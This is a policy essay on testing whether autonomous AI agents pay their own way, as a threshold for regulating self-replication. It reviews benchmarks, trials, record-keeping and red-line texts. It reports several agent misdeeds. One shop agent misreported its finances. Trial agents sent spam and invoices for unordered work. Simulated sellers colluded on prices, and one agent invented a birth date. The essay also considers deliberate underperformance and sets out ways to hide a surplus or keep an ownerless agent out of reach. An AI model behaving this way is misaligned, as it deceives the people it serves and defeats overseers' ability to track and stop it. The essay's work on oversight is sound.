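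An agent's bill doesn't necessarily fall when the price of a fixed level of performance falls. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that Epoch AI's analysis doesn't measure average prices. An agent that always buys the newest model might pay as much as before for better work. CatalystNeuro argues that cheaper AI leads people to spend more on it in total, because they find more uses for it.

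A rule shouldn't fix prices at their level in the year it takes effect. If prices fall at Epoch AI's rate, the inference that costs Agent A $1,350 today would cost $8 in two years, but a test using the old prices would still count it as $1,350. The test would then miss agents that had been covering their own costs for months.

Adjusting the old prices with an index would work only if the index were accurate. After two years, the $1,350 would become $54 if prices fell 5-fold each year, but $1.50 if they fell 30-fold each year.

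A better rule would specify how to calculate costs and use the prices on the day of the test. The regulator would record how many tokens the agent used and multiply that number by the current per-token price of a model that could do the same work. Using current prices matters most when the test covers a long period. If an agent did the same amount of work every day for a year while prices fell steadily 13-fold, its inference bills would total nearly five times what the work would cost at year-end prices. Those bills could show a loss even though the agent could now easily pay for itself.

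A finding that an agent isn't self-funding should also expire quickly, perhaps after three months. If an agent covers a little over half of its costs, and nearly all of those costs are inference, it would break even in about that time as inference prices fall, provided its earnings held steady. A regulator could put such agents on a watch list before they become self-funding.

As inference got cheaper, more ordinary agents would meet a break-even test, and the result would depend increasingly on other costs. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article commented that the cost of finished work includes retries and human checking, and probably falls much more slowly than the cost of a benchmark score. If inference prices fell for a year at Epoch AI's rate, Agent A would spend $104 on inference and $150 on hosting, accounts and fees. The engineer's six hours would still be worth $150, so a regulator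 would need to look more closely at the human help than at the price of tokens.

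## What agents have earned when left to pay their own way

Agent A's clients and bills are invented. In published trials where agents sold things to real customers, no agent has demonstrably covered all its own costs without human help. Agents do make money in simulations, where the customers are supplied for them. One real shop has reported a profit, though people did much of the work there.

### A simulated vending machine

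Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built the best-known simulation. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each task is easy, but the agent has to keep doing all of them correctly over more than 20 million tokens. Some models made a profit in most of their runs, but every model had runs that failed, for instance because the agent misread a delivery schedule or forgot what it had ordered.

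The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day for the machine, and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the top score, with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 comes second with $11,182. The record has risen by about $822 a month.

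Skill at buying explains much of the difference between models. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of earlier results, GPT-5.1 paid $2.40 a can for soda that sells for $2.50 to $3. When Gemini 3 Pro was quoted $1.50, it asked for a price of 50 or 60 cents.

Astra made a profit of about $15,015, or $41 a day. Andon Labs calculates the inference bill for each run separately, from the provider's token prices. A run produces 60 to 100 million tokens. Even if that bill comes on top of the simulated expenses, the profit would cover 100 million output tokens at up to $150 per million, although the agent would also have to pay for the text it reads. Astra would therefore probably pass a break-even test inside the simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 a year, so Astra still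 has room to improve.

But the simulation gives the agent several things that a real seller has to find. A fictional company provides the machine, the location and the storage. Customers arrive according to a formula based on the weather, the season and the price. The agent also doesn't have to show a bank a passport or risk having a platform close its account.

The standard version also has no rivals. Andon Labs runs another version in which several agents have vending machines on the same street. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a round in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its two competitors and soon sold below it. Copies of one agent with a shared wallet would have no reason to undercut each other, but they would still have to split one street's customers.

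### Finishing a job and getting paid for it

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can do paid freelance work. It consists of 240 real projects in 23 fields, from architecture to video animation, together worth more than $140,000 according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

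*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported that the best agent completed 2.5% of freelance jobs. Eight months later the top rate was 16%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Newer models may well do better.

Scale AI, which helped create the index, gives the median project as $200 for about 11.5 hours of work. If an agent attempted many such projects and clients paid for the 16% that were good enough, it would bring in $32 per attempt on average. Denain and colleagues estimated that inference costs $1 to $10 per hour of human work, which would put the cost of an attempt at $12 to $115. Their estimate was for software tasks at 2025 prices, and inference has become much cheaper since. Judged on skill alone, agents therefore seem close to breaking even.

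On a real marketplace, however, an agent that disappointed five out of six clients would soon have terrible reviews and might lose its account. The index also leaves out most of the work of selling. Each project comes with a brief, a price and an idea of what to deliver, and the agent doesn't have to find the client, outbid other freelancers, persuade someone to trust it, or chase a late payment.

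Brand and Burnham (2026) discuss this index and two similar ones in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*. They expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole professions. Epoch AI has since tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

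The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench covers part of what the freelance tests leave out, because some of its tasks involve obtaining resources. Models from 2025 could rent servers from cloud providers but struggled with financial companies' identity checks on new customers. Air and colleagues' hacking experiments showed that later models are much better at the technical side of replication, but identity checks still get in the way. Claude's blog post *I'm an AI Agent Trying to Make $10,000 in 30 Days* describes the first day of an experiment that started with no money. The agent tried to join selling platforms, which asked for a bank account, a code sent by text message and a profile photo, and it ended the day with $0.

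### Shops where people did the lifting

Agents' longest-running real businesses have been small shops. For the first phase of Project Vend, in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout iPad. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, managed the stock and set the prices. Anthropic reports that Claudius lost money over time, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far too cheaply. It would therefore have failed a break-even test even if its inference had been free.

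By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines run by AI agents in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. The machines had taken in more than $14,000 in total, but Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concludes that no agent had made a meaningful profit, even though staff intervened regularly. The agents also paid a fee for people to restock the machines and help with orders.

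One of these agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "happy hour" in which it sold $50 of store credit for $1. A customer ordered $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let the customer pay the $1,000 out of that credit. The agent's own account of its finances was badly misleading, since it later described the deal to Andon Labs as a "major cash injection". By its own estimate, the goods it had promised during the happy hour would cost $493,345, against $40 of revenue. It eventually canceled the orders.

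In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic switched to newer models and gave Claudius an AI boss, "Seymour Cash", to set targets and approve strategies. The Decoder reports that, by Anthropic's account, the kiosk became profitable and weeks with negative margins largely stopped.

This is the closest any of the real shops has come to passing. But a margin normally subtracts only the cost of the goods from sales, so it doesn't show whether the kiosk could also have paid for several AI agents holding long conversations with each other. Andon Labs handled the logistics, and Anthropic provided the premises and an office full of curious customers. A similar machine at the *Wall Street Journal* went bankrupt after reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock.

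Andon Labs' vending machine project grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year, according to *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A reporter who visited the San Francisco store in September 2026 found no customers and a business losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Distill Intelligence reports that Mona, another of the company's agents, has had sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor (a few thousand dollars). That figure leaves out the costs of rent, wages and inference, so it doesn't show whether Mona would meet a net self-funding threshold.

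### Automaton

Conway Research's *automaton*, released in February 2026, is much closer to what supporters of a break-even test have in mind. Its maker describes it as a self-improving, self-replicating agent that needs no human operator and "stops existing" if it cannot pay.

These are statements about how the software should work. General searches turn up no accounts showing what any automaton has earned or spent. The creator, who goes by Sigil, reports buying more servers for Conway Cloud, the service automatons run on. That suggests that people are starting automatons, or that Sigil expects them to. But it doesn't show that automatons are earning money, because an automaton can pay its first bills from its owner's seed money.

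The rule that an automaton stops when its money runs out doesn't make it self-funding either. One that is still running after six months may have found customers, or its owner may have regularly added money to its wallet, and only the payment records would show which.

### Diaries of agents looking for work

Several agents, or their owners, have published diaries of the agents' attempts to cover their own costs. These are anecdotes, and nobody has audited the figures. They may also be unrepresentative, since someone whose agent found a profitable niche would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

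The most detailed account is *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, a post by samiopenlife, an agent with a budget of $30 a day for inference. The agent earned its $50 in the second week by building a bot for a client, and earned nothing after that. Dev.to, a site for programmers, banned its account after about 30 days of articles, and Zenn, a Japanese equivalent, suspended it. Clients rejected every bid it made on a marketplace for AI agents, and another listing brought no jobs. The agent's income covered 2% of its inference bill, so it would have failed to fund itself even with no other costs.

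Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* may describe the same agent more favorably. It reports on six agents that each received $600 and no further instructions. Only one, called Sami, survived. If Sami is samiopenlife, the $600 would have lasted 20 days at $30 a day. Even with the $50 added, a sponsor must have paid the remaining $1,720 or so of the 79-day bill, so Sami's survival doesn't show that it was self-employed.

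The more ambitious Running Unattended gave an agent called Tally 60 days to turn $100 into $10,000 of revenue, without spam, fake reviews or pretending to be human. Tally writes in *A business with nobody at the desk* that a human opened the accounts, handed over a prepaid card and stepped back. Tally's first product was a $39 guide to running an agent like itself. On the second day, Tally found that another AI selling similar kits still reported no revenue after about 200 days in business.

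*Week 2* (Tally, 2026) reports that by day 15, October 12, 2026, Tally had scored 27 ideas and switched to visual effects for Godot, a program for making video games. A comparable effects pack had raised about $11,700 from 642 buyers. Tally's site had 61 visitors that week. Two people opened the checkout page, and neither paid. The 60 days would have ended on November 26, but general searches turn up no report of the final result.

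Tally's ledger for those two weeks shows $0 earned and $0 spent. A break-even test based only on this ledger would count that as a pass, because revenue equals costs. But Tally had completed 52 work sessions, all of which used inference, and the bill must have gone to the owner or an existing subscription.

People who work alongside their agents haven't necessarily done better. *30 days building with ClawdBot. $47 revenue, $411 overhead* describes an owner who treated an agent as a business partner for a month. Together they started more than a dozen projects and made one sale. The revenue covered 11% of the overhead, not counting the owner's unpaid labor.

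### Controlled trials in 2026

Trials with several agents, identical budgets and complete logs are more informative than diaries. Bottleneck Labs, a research company, began with a single agent. In its *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the model took over an existing iPhone app for 24 hours with $350 and unlimited tokens. The app went from 61 users to 66 and made no new revenue. The reported loss was $447, but the agent's cash fell by only $99.50, so most of the loss was presumably the cost of inference.

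The company then gave seven leading models $300 and a computer each, and told them to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. Staff had already set up bank accounts, email and a way to take card payments. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that the agents together spent about $360 and used about $2,800 of inference. They sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors. Their only revenue was $5 that one agent paid itself.

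The agents' methods got worse as their options ran out. Grok 4.5 collected job seekers' addresses from a public forum and sent them so many offers to rewrite their résumés that one recipient started a thread to complain. Qwen 3.8 offered to check programmers' code. When its email service limited its messages, it sent 50 strangers invoices for work they hadn't ordered, because the payment company would deliver those by email. Bottleneck Labs canceled all the invoices, which totaled $12,350. If the accounts had counted invoices as income, Qwen would have looked like the most successful agent in the trial by far.

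Most of the seven agents also spent much of the time paused. One of them, Muse, paused for over 40 hours straight. Pausing saves money when an agent can't find customers, but the agent can't break even this way because it still has to pay for hosting.

The most recent trial, and the most favorable to the agents, was Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which began on November 30, 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses. Under the rules described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, web hosting and the ability to take card payments. The agents couldn't send unsolicited messages. They had to deliver within 24 hours, make refunds easy, and sell something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

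All 15 businesses lost money. Adding each model's losses to its revenue gives an approximate figure for what it spent.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spending, without inference | Loss | Spending covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $447 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $1,013 | 41% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $1,282 | 9% |

Astra won because Andon Labs ranks the models by profit and Astra spent the least. It applied the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including a Santa actor who was available in time. Fable was the only model that could sell with any regularity. Of Fable's businesses, Rescheck Desk, which prepared energy-code reports for builders, covered the largest share of its costs. It appears to have taken in $316 from four sales and spent about $450, so it recovered about 70% of its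 spending.

Every sale came through Google Ads. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, while a typical business run by people manages about 4%. At a 4% rate, with the same clicks, the same average order and no extra delivery costs, Fable would have made about $1,642 in revenue and come within $69 of breaking even.

But the published losses leave out the cost of inference. If each business had spent as much on it as the average agent in the Bottleneck Labs trial, about $400, the 15 together would have lost around $8,700 instead of $2,742. This is a rough estimate, since the models and tasks were different.

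How much humans helped is also a little unclear. Faisal says that the rules allowed no human help, but adds that Astra made 21 requests for it and that Neon completed tasks the other agents passed to a person. The agents did start with accounts that someone else had opened.

These losses don't show that the models can't run a business. Seventy-seven hours is a very short trial, and a new business has to pay for its website and first advertisements before anyone has heard of it. Many human founders would also have lost money in that time. Luck matters a great deal over such a short period too, but it is unlikely to explain 15 losses out of 15. If each business had an even chance of making a profit, all 15 would lose money only about once in 33,000 trials.

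The results do change expectations about how agents might break even. Falling inference prices would bring Agent A to break-even within months, because it spends most of its money on inference. But they wouldn't have been enough for any of these 15 businesses, which lost money even before paying for inference. Those agents needed more customers for each dollar of advertising, and benchmark prices can't be used to predict when that will happen.

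### A test to run before release

A regulator could ask developers to test a model's ability to earn money before they release it. The trials so far suggest what such a test would need.

The seed money should be fixed, and it has to pay for inference. At the rate of the Bottleneck Labs trial, inference costs about $133 a day, so $1,000 would last about a week with no other spending. A reasonable design might use 20 separate runs with $5,000 each. An agent that kept spending $133 a day would run out after about 38 days unless it earned something. It could last longer by working less or by giving routine jobs to a cheaper model, as an agent without a sponsor would have to do.

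Each run could last 90 days, with the first 30 for setup and only the last 60 counting toward the result. Using 20 runs would also reduce the role of luck. The losing trading program from the earlier example would show a combined profit across 20 independent 60-day runs only about 4% of the time. For the runs to be independent, the agents would have to start different businesses, since 20 shops selling Christmas cards would all lose sales in January.

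A combined total could hide one very good business among 19 failures. That matters for replication, because an agent can copy the business that works and drop the others. In the EternalSeedBox simulation, a few rich servers kept the whole fleet going. The tester should therefore report each run separately and repeat the best one, because a run that does well only the first time was probably lucky.

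"No human help" has to allow for some help with setup, because in practice a person or company must open the bank account. A test that made agents get around this would require them to deceive banks. A simpler approach is to give every agent the same starting kit, as Andon Labs did, then record and refuse all further requests. Testers can separately study whether an agent could obtain the kit by itself, using imitation banks and identity checks, much as RepliBench did.

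The tester should charge the agent's wallet for all its costs, including advertising, refunds, and inference at the public price. Revenue should include only money that has arrived and that customers can no longer easily reclaim, which would exclude Qwen's invoices.

Customers also shouldn't know that they are part of a test, though the agents can say openly that they are AIs. People who enjoy the experiment may buy things to support it, and Tally's $39 guide was partly an appeal to them. Such income is closer to the donations that made Truth Terminal rich, or to the sympathy that iLands agents ask for, than to ordinary sales.

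Only comparing revenue with costs would reward inactivity. An agent that slept for all 60 days would lose very little, and might lose nothing on a free hosting plan. Testers should therefore set a minimum revenue, perhaps $500 per run, and publish revenue and costs separately. This would also make it easier to notice a model that could have earned money but didn't try. Astra's caution may have been sensible, but a model could behave the same way to avoid a legal duty.

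Safety training poses a harder problem because it could make the test underestimate the danger. Fable refused to enter a false birth date on a sign-up form, though Neon twice made one up. Astra wouldn't accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses. A criminal who removed these inhibitions from a downloadable model might get an agent that earns more. A regulator can't test such an agent on real customers, so the best option is probably to run the safety-trained version in the real market and test fraud only on simulated victims. The real-market result would then be a low estimate of what a less scrupulous copy might earn. The gap may not be large, though, since the Bottleneck Labs agents earned nothing from spam and unsolicited invoices.

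The 20 runs would put $100,000 at risk, which is little for a company that spends billions on computing. The three-month delay in releasing a new model would be a bigger burden, and developers would press for a shorter test with noisier results. A regulator could compromise by allowing a limited release during the test. An agent that failed only because of its inference bill might pass at lower prices a few months later, but one that couldn't find customers would need a new trial with a better model or better tools.

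## Getting the records and detecting evasion

Companies that sell inference and hosting to an agent have records of what it costs to run, while marketplaces and payment firms have records of what it earns. An operator may have both. Agent A's engineer could probably combine them in an evening, but a developer who gave an agent its own wallet and then stopped managing it may have neither.

### What an inspector would ask for

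Suppose a regulator notices Agent A's profile on Upwork and wants to know whether the agent broke even over the past 30 days. The evidence is in five places, under a different label in each.

| Record | Who has it | What it is filed under |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Model provider | The employer's account and an API key |
| Hosting | Hosting company | The engineer's payment card |
| Client payments and commission | Upwork | The engineer's name |
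| Token sales and gifts | Anyone who reads the blockchain | A wallet address |
| Hours of human help | The engineer | Possibly nothing |

The inspector could start with Upwork, which has records of who opened the account and where the money goes. Those payments lead to the wallet, and payments out of the wallet may lead to the hosting company. The server there stores the agent's program, including its API key, a password that the program sends with each request to the model. The model provider can then look up the usage recorded under that key.

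Providers already keep most of the records needed for this last step. OpenAI's *Costs*, a reference page for developers, describes daily spending that a customer can break down by project, user or API key. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* describes token counts for each key, but it breaks down costs only by workspace or type of charge. An inspector could work out the cost for each key by multiplying its tokens by a published price, which the test may require anyway.

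Neither company's records have a field for an individual agent, so the match fails if several programs share a key. Suppose Agent A shares a key with nine of the employer's other programs, and the bill for all ten is $5,400. If Agent A took in $1,400 and spent $150 on hosting and fees, it could have made as much as $1,250 or lost as much as $4,150, depending on its share of the bill. Anthropic can report usage by the minute, so comparing that usage with the server's activity log might narrow the range, unless the other programs were busy at the same time. Requiring each agent to have its own key would solve this problem, and an honest operator could comply in a few minutes.

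The match also fails if payment records don't connect the wallet to the server. Agent A's engineer pays for hosting by card, so the inspector would have to ask the engineer or the card company.

European marketplaces already report some of the revenue. Under an EU directive called DAC7, they tell tax authorities what each seller received each quarter, how many jobs that covered and what commission they charged, according to the Irish tax authority's *Reporting obligations for platform operators*. Sellers also receive an overview, which the Dutch tax authority's *DAC7 for sellers* suggests using for their own records.

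However, quarterly totals are too coarse for a 30-day test. The law may also have a gap. International Tax Review's *DAC7 adds reporting obligations for EU digital platform operators* describes a reportable service as work by "one or more individuals", and Agent A isn't an individual. In practice, a marketplace would probably report the engineer, whose name is on the account.

Similar rules for companies that handle cryptocurrency took effect in January 2026, according to the European Commission's *DAC8*. *Crypto transaction reporting from 2026*, by the tax adviser MDDP, says these companies must report the date, type and value of each user's transactions, with the first reports due by January 31, 2027. An agent that holds its own keys isn't a customer of any such company, at least until it exchanges its coins for ordinary money.

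### What a public blockchain shows

A public blockchain is a shared ledger that anyone can read. It records the amount and time of each payment and the addresses that sent and received it. If an agent uses one address to collect its income and pay its bills, its income and spending are both public.

The ledger doesn't show who or what controls an address, or what a payment was for. *The Agent Economy* points out that creating an address takes only a pair of cryptographic keys, which a program can generate without an identity check.

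*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the apparent trade between agents is real, using payments made through x402, a system that lets software pay for things automatically. Over 280 days ending in June 2026, x402 carried about 137 million payments worth $44 million on the Base blockchain. In 21% of the payments, wallets paid themselves or passed money around a closed loop. Another 64% went between wallets in the same linked group, and only 15% reached anyone outside a group the researchers could identify.

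Ling and colleagues could only estimate the value of independent trade at between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only payments that demonstrably reached a service they could name. An inspector with one suspect could get a more precise figure by questioning its customers, but adding up the payments into a wallet could give a meaningless total, because a wallet can pay itself, as three in the study did about 27 million times.

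Identical payments and round-the-clock activity are weak evidence of fake sales, because honest agents show both patterns too. Ling and colleagues instead checked whether the money ever reached an outsider. In one group, a funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and the wallets made 31.6 million payments to a central address. That address sent 98% of the $415,765 it received back to the funder, so the operation cost about $6,900. The researchers don't claim to know the purpose of the payments or whether a real business was behind them.

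Grouping wallets by who funds them can also mislead a regulator. Companies that provide wallets for their customers' agents often fund them all from a single account, so the regulator might mistake thousands of unrelated customers for one agent with many wallets. The wallet company could correct this by giving the regulator its customer list, though that would somewhat reduce the customers' privacy.

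A public register that linked agents to addresses would help, but the existing ones are poor. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined ERC-8004, a voluntary registration system with more than 170,000 agents on three blockchains. Only 3% to 15% of the agents on each blockchain had a valid registration file and a working service. The researchers could reliably attribute a payment to an agent only if it went directly to an address that exactly one agent claimed at the time. Of 669 customer reviews that cited an x402 payment, 668 led to one shared escrow account, which later pays agents at addresses they haven't declared in the register.

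Small sales may not appear individually. Polygon, which runs a blockchain network, notes that some payment companies combine many payments before recording them. The inspector would need the companies' own records for those sales.

### Records from x402 and AP2

When an agent requests something through x402, the seller's server replies with a price and the agent signs a payment. A company called a facilitator then submits the payment to the blockchain. According to *Hardening x402* (2026), the agent's message includes the item's web address, a description and a reason for the payment, and goes to both the seller and the facilitator. Both can therefore tell what a payment was for if they keep the message.

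Proof of delivery is weaker. *A402* (2026) points out that facilitators submit payments without checking that the seller has done the work. x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts* describes signed receipts that sellers can choose to issue. A receipt gives the item, the buyer's address and the time, but not the amount, which is in a separate signed offer. By default, it also omits the transaction number that would link it to the blockchain. An inspector would need to combine the receipt, the offer and the blockchain record. Even then, an agent selling to its own copy could sign a valid receipt for worthless work.

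AP2, a payment protocol announced by Google, is more useful for finding sponsors. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies one signed authorization for what an agent buys and another for how it pays, each with a receipt. Either a user or a trusted company that provides the agent authorizes each purchase, so an inspector could trace who authorized it. The merchant may be able to supply the purchase record, and the payment companies may be able to supply the payment record.

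However, AP2 mainly documents what agents buy, so it would cover Agent A's income only if clients used AP2 to hire it. The specification also leaves open how long companies must keep the records and how anyone would retrieve them, so a break-even law would have to specify both. An agent without a user or a trusted provider would presumably pay some other way.

### Ways to hide a surplus

Suppose Agent A has switched to the cheaper model from the earlier example. It takes in $1,400 over 30 days and costs $975, including $150 for the engineer's time, which leaves a surplus of $425. The engineer wants the accounts to show a loss and could use tricks that a tax inspector would recognize.

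The simplest way to evade the threshold is to take the money out. The engineer could charge Agent A a $500 "management fee" and report a $75 loss. The $975 in costs already includes the engineer's work at its market value, so the inspector should count the whole $500 as profit paid out. This would require honest operators to record their hours, which is a nuisance for someone who helps for five minutes at a time.

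A less obvious method is to set up a company that charges Agent A $500 for "code review". The inspector should replace that charge with the price an unrelated seller would ask, or ignore the charge if no real work took place or the money comes back to the agent. Inference charges are easy to check because providers publish their prices, but custom software has no standard price, so a business that runs its agents through a subsidiary might have to keep justifying ordinary charges.

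If Agent A is split into several agents and every dollar stays in the accounts, their results still add up to $425, so at least one of them must make a profit. But they can all escape the test if the law exempts small agents. With an exemption for revenue below $500, three agents that each took in about $467 would all be exempt.

Some exemption from bookkeeping is hard to avoid. Four hours of bookkeeping a month at $25 an hour would cost $100. That is 7% of Agent A's revenue, but about 14 times the roughly $7 a month that an average iLands agent spends to run.

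The regulator can counter this by combining agents under common control before applying the exemption. In Ling and colleagues' data, 112 wallets made just over half of the payments, but once the researchers had grouped the wallets by operator, only three operators accounted for a similar share. To protect honest wallet companies, the regulator could require two independent signs of a connection, such as shared funding and money flowing back to the funder. When Ling and colleagues gave groups with only one sign the benefit of the doubt, the share of payments classed as fictitious or internal fell from 85% to 72%, so requiring a second sign would still catch most of these payments.

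The engineer could also move income to another period by asking a client to pay $500 on day 31, or bring costs forward by paying $720 for a year of hosting at once. The inspector can undo both by counting income when the work is done and spreading the hosting bill over the year, as with late payments and hardware. Dating the income is easy for most x402 sales, because the buyer pays and receives the item at about the same time. But if a website takes three months to build, the operator has to estimate how much of the work fell in each month, and two honest people could easily disagree by more than $425.

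Finally, the engineer could label sales as gifts. Suppose the $820 from clients came from four people who paid $205 each. If they described their payments as donations, only $30 from each would count under the limit per giver, reducing the $820 to $120. Agent A's total revenue would fall to $700, and it would show a loss of $275.

A payment should count as a sale, whatever it is called, if the payer received work worth about that much. The regulator could presume that any payment within a week of delivery was a sale, unless the operator showed otherwise. This would burden people who give software away and ask for tips, since many users tip just after downloading.

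### Agents without a cooperative operator

These rules assume that somebody keeps accounts and responds to inspectors, but the agents for which a break-even test matters most may have nobody who does either. Qu and colleagues raise this problem for regulation in general. Legal liability deters an owner whom the authorities can identify, but the person who launched an agent may have lost interest, lost control of it or been anonymous from the start. A test that relied on filed accounts would then burden honest operators and miss the agents it was meant to catch.

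Even an agent without an operator usually has to buy computing from someone. The law could therefore address part of the problem by requiring model providers and hosting companies to check their customers' identities, issue separate keys and record which address paid for which service. This would supply the link missing from the blockchain, and the inspector could then look up the address's income.

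For x402, such duties would need to reach relatively few companies. Ling and colleagues found 30 facilitators on Base, the largest of which handled 64% of payments. Blocking payments is also technically feasible, since Figment's facilitator already refuses to settle payments involving addresses flagged by its sanctions screening.

Duties on providers work less well if the agent buys inference through a reseller. Qu and colleagues note that some services sell access to AI models for cryptocurrency, and the company behind the model may know only the reseller. An agent that runs a downloaded model on a rented server leaves no token records with a model provider, only a bill for the server, and an agent running on hijacked computers has no supplier. A provider may also be in a country that doesn't impose these duties. *The Agent Economy* proposes that agents rent chips from many separate owners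 through a blockchain, so there might be no large company to inspect.

The law could also presume that a lineage is self-funding if it has run for 90 days and nobody can show who pays for it. An honest operator could overturn this presumption with a few card statements, although a hobbyist who had lost the receipts might struggle. If nobody came forward, the regulator could treat the lineage as self-funding without seeing any accounts.

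The presumption would cover some agents that are spending their savings, which seems tolerable because they don't currently need a sponsor either. But it would change the test considerably, because the result for an agent with no known operator would depend on whether the regulator can find a sponsor, and the agent's revenue and costs would hardly matter. That may be closer to what the test's supporters want, but it makes most of the accounting unnecessary for the agents they worry about most. The presumption also settles only the agent's legal status, so somebody would still have to find the agent and stop it.

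The third option is to act against the agent's money, which requires finding its wallet but not its owner. The company that issues a stablecoin, a token meant to hold a fixed value such as one dollar, can usually freeze the coins at a given address. Most x402 payments use the stablecoin USDC, so freezing could work if the authorities act before the agent moves its money. But no company can freeze bitcoin in a wallet whose keys the agent holds, and servers the agent has already paid for would keep running. Freezing the wrong address could also cut off a wallet company's unrelated customers.

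Together, these measures might work fairly well against an ownerless agent that buys its inference from a large company and holds stablecoins. They would do much less against one that runs a downloaded model on hidden hardware and holds bitcoin.

### What providers can see of money and of copies

The same companies would be the main sources for a count of copies.

| Company | What it can see of money | What it can see of copies |
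|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Tokens used and bills paid | Requests, but not how many copies sent them |
| Hosting company | Rent paid | Servers running, but not how many copies are on each |
| Marketplace | Sales and commission | Seller accounts |
| Payment firm | Payments in and out | Usually nothing |

The payment firm is the only company that might see both the agent's revenue and its costs, and only if the agent uses one account for everything. Even then, it would see the price the agent paid for inference, not the market price. In most cases, a break-even test therefore needs records from at least two companies that can agree they are describing the same agent.

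A hosting company can roughly count copies from its own records. If a customer rents one server on Monday and 40 by Friday, the company will see the increase long before anyone could prepare 30 days of accounts. But it couldn't tell from billing records alone whether the customer is a lineage of agents or an online shop preparing for Christmas. The count could also be too low, because one server can run many copies if they buy their inference elsewhere. A model provider that counts API keys could undercount too, since ten copies sharing a key can look like a single busy agent.

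Spreading out makes both kinds of evidence harder to use. A lineage with two servers at each of 20 hosting companies would look small to each company. A regulator could find all 40 servers only by combining the companies' records and linking the servers through something they shared, such as a wallet or API key.

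## Break-even compared with counting copies

The best-known red lines on AI self-replication don't set a maximum number of copies. Some depend on whether a person approved the copying, and others on whether a model is capable of it. So besides break-even and copy-counting, a drafter could choose an approval test, which an agent would fail by copying itself without permission from a responsible person.

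### The wording of existing red lines

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing through the International Dialogues on AI Safety and issued the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. The statement would prohibit AI systems that can copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance", which includes building new systems that are at least about as capable. The limit depends on approval rather than the number of copies, so a million approved copies would be allowed. One unapproved copy would cross the line, and so would a model that is able to copy itself without approval but never does.

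The World Economic Forum (2025) lists "unauthorized self-replication" among the things AI systems must not do. This prohibition also depends on permission, but it applies to a system's actions rather than its capabilities.

An earlier scientists' statement, CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, recommends red lines that would require the immediate shutdown of an AI system, "including all copies". Carrying out the shutdown would require finding every copy, but the decision to order it wouldn't depend on how many there were.

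The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to meet some of their duties under the AI Act. Its part on severe risks, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists "capabilities to self-replicate" among the possible sources of such risks and describes self-replication as one way humans could lose control of a model. Loss of control is one of four risks that companies must always assess, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The chapter treats the number of users and the ability to run in parallel as background factors and sets no limit for either.

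Permission matters in the reporting rules of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The Code uses the term "(self-)exfiltration" for a model's weights leaving secure storage through the actions of the model itself or an unauthorized person. A company that learns of such a breach has five days to report it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) describes a model that can survive, replicate, resist shutdown, "acquire resources to maintain and scale its own operations", and commit crimes that together cause severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition applies whether the model follows instructions or acts on its own initiative. The phrase about resources comes closer to break-even than anything in the other texts, but a model could satisfy it with stolen computing as well as with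 income.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. At the highest of its three levels for loss of control, a model can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". The framework's list of what causes loss of control resembles the EU's but leaves out self-replication.

Google DeepMind has used the term "self-proliferation". *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0 for related skills in April 2024. The company's later frameworks may use different wording.

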